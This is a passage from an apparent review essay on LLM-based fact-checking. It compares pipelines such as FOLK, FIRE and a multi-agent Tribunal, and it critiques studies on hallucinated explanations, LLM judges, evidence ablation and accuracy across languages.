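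These results also complicate the survey's account of outdated knowledge. Vykopal and colleagues warn that models sometimes rely on what they learned in training over newer evidence. A model might repeat an old murder figure even with the revised statistics in its prompt. Claude seems to have made the opposite mistake, giving up correct answers when the evidence was poor. Telling a model to rely strictly on the documents may fix the first problem and worsen the second. The survey suggests having the system establish which period the claim and each document refer to before it gives a verdict, which would help with old figures but not with irrelevant passages.

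### Fixed steps or repeated searches

FOLK, a system from 2023, follows a fixed sequence that starts with rewriting a claim as logical statements. For the full murder post, these might match the three claims that decomposition produced. FOLK then turns each statement into a question, answers it from web search results, and combines the answers into a verdict. If the post requires all three statements to be true, one false statement makes the whole claim false.

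HiSS, from the same year, also splits the claim and works through the parts in turn. For each question, the model decides whether it can answer from memory or needs to search. This avoids some searches, but the model may rely on an outdated figure instead of looking it up.

Anyone can inspect the intermediate answers of such systems and see where a verdict went wrong, but early mistakes carry through to the end. If the first step drops "from 2019 to 2020", the system may find accurate statistics for the wrong years and use them to support a false verdict. Vykopal and colleagues note that most current systems can't go back and revise an earlier decision.

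FIRE, published in 2025, combines searching and judging in a loop. In each round, the model either gives a verdict or generates another search query. This should lead to fewer searches for easy claims and more for hard ones, provided the model can distinguish the two.

Usmanova and colleagues tested a simplified system of this type with Claude Opus 4.8. The system started with three passages and could retrieve eight in a second round. It used the second round for 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the 55 ClimateCheck claims, an average of about 1.3 rounds per claim. Compared with a single search, correct verdicts rose from 24 to 30 on AVeriTeC and fell from 33 to 31 on ClimateCheck.

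On AVeriTeC, the system got 33 claims wrong but had searched again for only 16, so it stopped after the first round on at least 17 of the claims it got wrong. This supports the survey's warning that a model's confidence is an unreliable signal for when to stop searching.

### More roles or a larger model

Other systems divide the work among several LLM agents. Vykopal and colleagues say that specialised agents perform better on complex claims but cost more to run and are harder to coordinate. To find out whether the extra agents are worth it, researchers have to compare them with other uses of the same computing budget.

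In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested single models, a vote among five answers from one model, and a procedure they call a Tribunal on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each claim came with the evidence that human annotators had recorded for it, mixed with passages written for other claims. No system could search for more evidence.

In the Tribunal, two agents quote passages that bear on the claim, and software checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor model then judges each quotation without being given the side it was meant to support. Software derives the verdict from the quotations that pass, and the Tribunal abstains if none do.

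| Method | Correct of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one answer | 186 | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, one answer | 156 | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B, one answer | 157 | 3,909 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one answer, replaced when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

Voting and the combined system each raised accuracy by about three percentage points, using roughly five times the computation. The roles therefore improved accuracy no more than asking the same model five times, which supports the survey's point about computation but not its optimism about specialised agents. However, most of these claims were probably simpler than the ones such agents are meant for. Unlike voting, the Tribunal also produces a list of quotations that a fact-checker can inspect.

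The larger models did worse because they answered "not enough information" more often. Qwen 27B gave that answer for 151 claims, against 93 for the 9B model, though it was right slightly more often on the claims it did decide. In one case, the claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the attack and the sentences but not the names. The 9B model accepted the claim. The 27B model's failure to accept it is defensible, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

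Sahitaj and colleagues found that larger models did better, but their study had no label for insufficient evidence. This may explain much of the disagreement. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed their prompt on the 9B model and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so a different setup might favour larger models.

Using models from different companies didn't make their errors independent either. Qwen 27B and Google's Gemma both got 124 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Vykopal and colleagues warn that agents with similar biases can agree on a false conclusion, and these results suggest that using different suppliers may not prevent it.

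The vote also showed how easily verdicts change. The researchers asked the 9B model about each claim five times, changing only the order of the passages, and all five answers agreed for 200 of the 300 claims. This supports the survey's concern about sensitivity to prompts and its recommendation that benchmarks report how much results vary instead of relying on one fixed prompt.

Finally, the researchers removed the real evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal built from it did so on 38. One of the claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both quoting agents picked a passage about a prank website called React 365, and the software check passed the quotation because it was genuine. The auditor then treated the website as the source of the claim, and the Tribunal ruled the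 claim false.

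## Testing for hallucinated explanations and for weakness outside English

The auditor's misreading of the React 365 passage is an intrinsic hallucination, Vykopal and colleagues' term for an error about the evidence the model was given. In an extrinsic hallucination, the model invents evidence. In a verification hallucination, it reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

Suppose the murder claim comes with an official table showing 5.0 murders per 100,000 people in 2019 and 6.3 in 2020. That is a 26 percent rise, so the correct label is "supported".

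| Type | What a model might write | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | "The rate fell from 6.3 to 5.0." | Swaps the two years |
| Extrinsic | "The interior minister confirmed the figure in March." | The evidence mentions no minister |
| Verification | "Supported, because murders always rise after police budgets are cut." | Right label, but the reason ignores the table |

Verification hallucinations are easy to miss, because a benchmark that scores only the label gives them full marks.

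### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

According to the survey, empirical studies suggest that roughly 80 percent of zero-shot explanations contain hallucinated details. The survey cites only one study for this, *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo political claims from the PolitiHop dataset, together with the evidence and the correct label, so the model only had to explain the verdict. Four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed two qualification tests checked 20 of the explanations for nine types of error. They found four explanations faithful, and the 80 percent figure comes from the other 16.

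With a sample of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between about 58 and 92 percent. PolitiHop is also a hard test because each claim requires the model to combine several pieces of evidence.

The workers counted other errors besides hallucinations. The nine error types include overgeneralisation, incoherent reasoning and irrelevant evidence. For example, one claim was that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy had written a list of political jokes. An explanation that mentioned his famous "redneck" jokes would count as unfaithful because they are irrelevant to the claim, even though the evidence mentions them.

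Vykopal and colleagues add that such explanations are often persuasive enough for human reviewers to accept uncritically. In the study by Kim and colleagues, however, human annotators caught errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed. Those annotators were trained to look for errors, so the result doesn't show how a casual reader would do. The study supports only the conclusion that an old model usually made at least one mistake when it explained difficult political verdicts, not a hallucination rate for LLMs in general.

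### Two critics and an editor

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with a debate between copies of the same model. One critic looks for the nine error types, and the other looks for any error without the list. Each then reads the other's comments and revises its own. A judge decides only whether the two critics agree. Once they agree or reach a fixed limit on rounds, an editor rewrites the explanation using both sets of comments.

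| Method | Faithful explanations, of 20 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4 | 25 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 42 |
| One model revising its own work | 4 | 32 |
| Debate | 6 | 17 |

The debate produced the fewest errors, but its gain of two faithful explanations could easily be due to chance, and 14 of the 20 explanations still had faults. The poor result for chain-of-thought is a useful warning because researchers often recommend it to make explanations more reliable.

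The debate can also introduce mistakes. In the Foxworthy case, the first draft correctly said that the claim suggests he wrote the list. One critic objected that the claim doesn't suggest this but "falsely attributes" the list to him. The other critic adopted the objection, the judge found that they agreed, and the editor changed the sentence.

### Scoring an explanation

Having people read every explanation is slow and expensive, so researchers usually score explanations automatically. The oldest method compares a model's wording with a version written by a person, as CheckThat! did for normalized claims. Suppose the person wrote "The murder rate rose by 26 percent from 2019 to 2020, according to official statistics." If the model writes "fell" instead of "rose", 14 of the 15 words still match. A correct explanation that calculates the increase from the two yearly rates would share far fewer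 words and score lower.

Newer measures compare meaning instead of exact words. They handle paraphrases better, but Rahman and colleagues point out that a factually wrong text can still score high.

An LLM can also grade the explanation against a rubric, for example by scoring from 1 to 5 how accurately it reflects the evidence. The judge can detect that "fell" contradicts the table, and it can grade thousands of explanations. However, Vykopal and colleagues warn that LLM judges may overrate text from models trained on similar data and may reward persuasive writing over sound evidence. The judges' scores can also change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next.

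The survey reports that these LLM judges' scores correlate well with human ratings when researchers design the rubric carefully. In Kim and colleagues' study, however, GPT-4 Turbo gave every method an average of at least 4.7 out of 5. On three of the four versions of the rubric, it rated chain-of-thought above zero-shot, although the human annotators found chain-of-thought far worse.

They measured agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the annotators with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank the same items. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The four versions of the rubric scored between 0.008 and 0.150. Without ties, 0.150 would mean that GPT-4 Turbo and the annotators ranked about 58 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. Listing the error types in the rubric and grading one sentence at a time gave the best result, but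 agreement was still poor.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer models may be better judges. A research team can check this by having people grade a sample of its own explanations and comparing their scores with the judge's. A high correlation reported for a different task or dataset can't replace this check, as the gap between Kim and colleagues' results and the survey's summary suggests.

A third method, used by tools such as FActScore, measures the share of an explanation's statements that a source supports. If the source supports six of eight statements, the explanation scores 0.75. Checking each statement shows a fact-checker which ones to correct, but the score counts them all equally, even if one of the unsupported statements is the murder rate itself.

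Over-splitting can also distort this score. If the tool breaks one of the six supported statements into three supported ones, the same explanation scores 8/10, or 0.80. The method doesn't penalise omissions, so a vague explanation with only two statements can score 1.0 if both are supported. And if the source is unreliable, the tool will count false statements as supported.

### Taking the evidence away

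An explanation can score well on all of these measures even if the model would have given the same verdict without the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* by removing the sentences a model cites.

The model receives a claim with a set of numbered sentences, and it returns a label and the numbers of the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four more rounds. They use only claims that the evidence supports or refutes, so a model that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once that evidence is gone. In one example, Llama 3 8B cited a sentence about where the band Queen was formed. When the researchers removed it, the model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead.

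The main score, immediate sensitivity, is 1 − a₁/a₀, where a₀ is accuracy with all the evidence and a₁ is accuracy after the first removal. A score of 1 means the model no longer gives any of the original correct labels. The table converts the published scores back into percentage accuracy on FEVER, a large set of claims checked against Wikipedia.

| Model | All evidence | After one removal | After four removals |
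|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87 | 39 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83 | 27 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 47 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96 | 86 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 96 | 1 | 0 |

Most of Deng and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. Three of the four off-the-shelf models lost more than half of their correct answers after one removal, and Gemini and Qwen lost nearly all of them by the end. Some of the answers that remained after the first removal may also have been legitimate, because a second sentence in the document supported the claim.

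On SciFact, all four models lost at least 93 percent of their correct answers by the final round. Models have probably memorized Wikipedia better than scientific abstracts, so results on FEVER, which is based on Wikipedia, overstate how often models would rely on memory for obscure claims.

The result for ordinary fine-tuning is more worrying. The fine-tuned model had the highest accuracy at the start and hardly changed its answers when the evidence was removed. Part of the reason is that its training data left out claims labelled "not enough information", so it had no examples of when to abstain. That explains why it kept choosing between "supported" and "refuted", but not why it was right 86 percent of the time. It may have relied on memorized facts, clues in the wording of the claims, or evidence that the removals had missed.

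To remedy this, Deng and colleagues train the model on each claim twice, once with the full text, when it should give the correct label and cite the evidence, and once with the evidence removed, when it should answer "not enough information". Because the datasets don't mark every useful sentence, three other LLMs first look for additional evidence, and the researchers keep the sentences that at least two of those models select.

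A near-perfect result on FEVER is unsurprising, since the training closely resembles the test. The results on other datasets are better evidence that the method works. Without further training, the model's immediate sensitivity was at least 0.92 on SciFact, ClimateFEVER and Check-COVID.

On ClimateFEVER, the new method was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, at 75 percent compared with 84. But when a correct answer also had to cite at least one correct piece of evidence, the new method did better, at 69 percent compared with 62. The second measure matters more for a fact-checker who has to publish the evidence. The training would also make a system abstain more often when its search fails, which is safer than a confident guess but leaves more work for people.

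### How much of the research is in English

All the results in this section so far come from English datasets, as do most results in the field. The share of surveyed papers that used only English fell from 81 percent (56 of 69) in the survey's 2024 version to 74 percent (148 of 199) in the current one. The share on two or more languages rose from 16 percent (11 papers) to 23 percent (45), while the share on a single language other than English stayed at about 3 percent (two papers, then six).

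This is weak evidence of a trend because the survey's search and scope changed. At the 2024 rate, 199 papers would include about 32 multilingual ones, so the rise is only 13 papers. The 2025 CheckThat! task on claim normalization alone could account for much of that. A paper that adds one language to English also counts the same as one that tests more than a hundred.

### Ways to handle other languages

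The simplest approach is to write the instructions in English and leave the claim in its original language. Models often follow English instructions more reliably, and developers need only one prompt. But the model may misunderstand an idiom or a local reference in the claim. If the instructions are in the claim's language, developers have to prepare a prompt for each language and detect the language correctly.

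Developers can also translate the claim into English first. Vykopal and colleagues report that this improves performance, though in the tests of claim matching it helped some models much more than others. Translation can lose small words that change what a claim asserts. The German sentence "Der Minister soll zurückgetreten sein" means that the minister is said to have resigned. If the translation drops "is said to", a report of a rumour becomes a statement of fact, which may change the verdict.

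Fine-tuning one model on several languages lets languages with little data benefit from the others, but those with the most data can dominate the training. A separate model for each language avoids that problem and often works well, but it needs labelled data for every language and is expensive to maintain.

When a language has no labelled data, researchers can train a model on English examples and apply it directly to that language. This transfer works best between languages that share a script or have similar grammar, so English examples help less with Telugu than with Dutch. Synthetic examples can partly make up for the missing data, but they introduce translation errors.

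### Five models on 61,514 claims

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, taken from fact-checks dated 2007 to 2024. The models received the claims without evidence and had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". The researchers counted the ratings "partly false" and "misleading" as false.

GPT-4o's reported accuracy was 73.31 percent, but it gave no verdict on 43.02 percent of claims. Accuracy must therefore cover only the claims that a model answered, because GPT-4o answered just 57 percent of them and could not have got 73 percent of the total right. A follow-up test confirms this, since GPT-4o gave verdicts on 917 of 1,970 newer claims and its reported accuracy of 83.53 percent equals 766 correct answers out of 917.

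The last two columns of the table show what this means for the whole set of claims. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy when it answered | No verdict | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.31 | 43.02 | 42 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.44 | 16.57 | 58 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.82 | 10.36 | 57 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.55 | 25.57 | 41 | 34 |
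| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.41 | 36.68 | 34 | 30 |

GPT-4o was right about fewer claims than GPT-3.5 or the small Llama model, but it was wrong about far fewer. It would be the best choice for a newsroom that considers a false verdict much worse than none. Declining to judge a claim without evidence is often sensible, though Saju and colleagues treat GPT-4o's high no-verdict rate as a serious limitation. Their published examples include a "claim" that is actually an Italian headline, which translates as "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration". All five models gave no verdict on it, which is the only reasonable answer.

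The detailed results by language cover only GPT-3.5. Of the claims it answered, it was wrong on 49.9 percent in Serbian, 46 percent in Arabic and 41.9 percent in Polish, but only 17.1 percent in German and 12.5 percent in Dutch. A shortage of training text can't fully explain this pattern, because Arabic and Polish both have plenty of text online.

Some of the gap may come from the claims themselves, since fact-checkers in different countries choose different subjects, and GPT-3.5 did worse on older claims and on economic ones. Saju and colleagues adjusted for several such differences and still found that the odds of a correct answer in Arabic were 0.43 times those in English. If the model were right on 75 percent of English claims, it would be right on about 56 percent of comparable Arabic claims.

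GPT-4o judged the newer claims with 83.53 percent accuracy, but they concerned events after its training data ended, so accuracy in this test isn't necessarily a sign of knowledge. The model may have relied on how plausible the claims sounded. Fact-checkers also tend to publish more articles about false claims than true ones, so a model that tends to answer "false" would do well anyway.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and none could search for evidence. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, which have more factual knowledge and can often search the web. The differences between languages may also have changed. Testing the same claims in every language would make the comparison fairer, but Vykopal and colleagues caution that translated benchmarks may not reflect the false claims that circulate locally.
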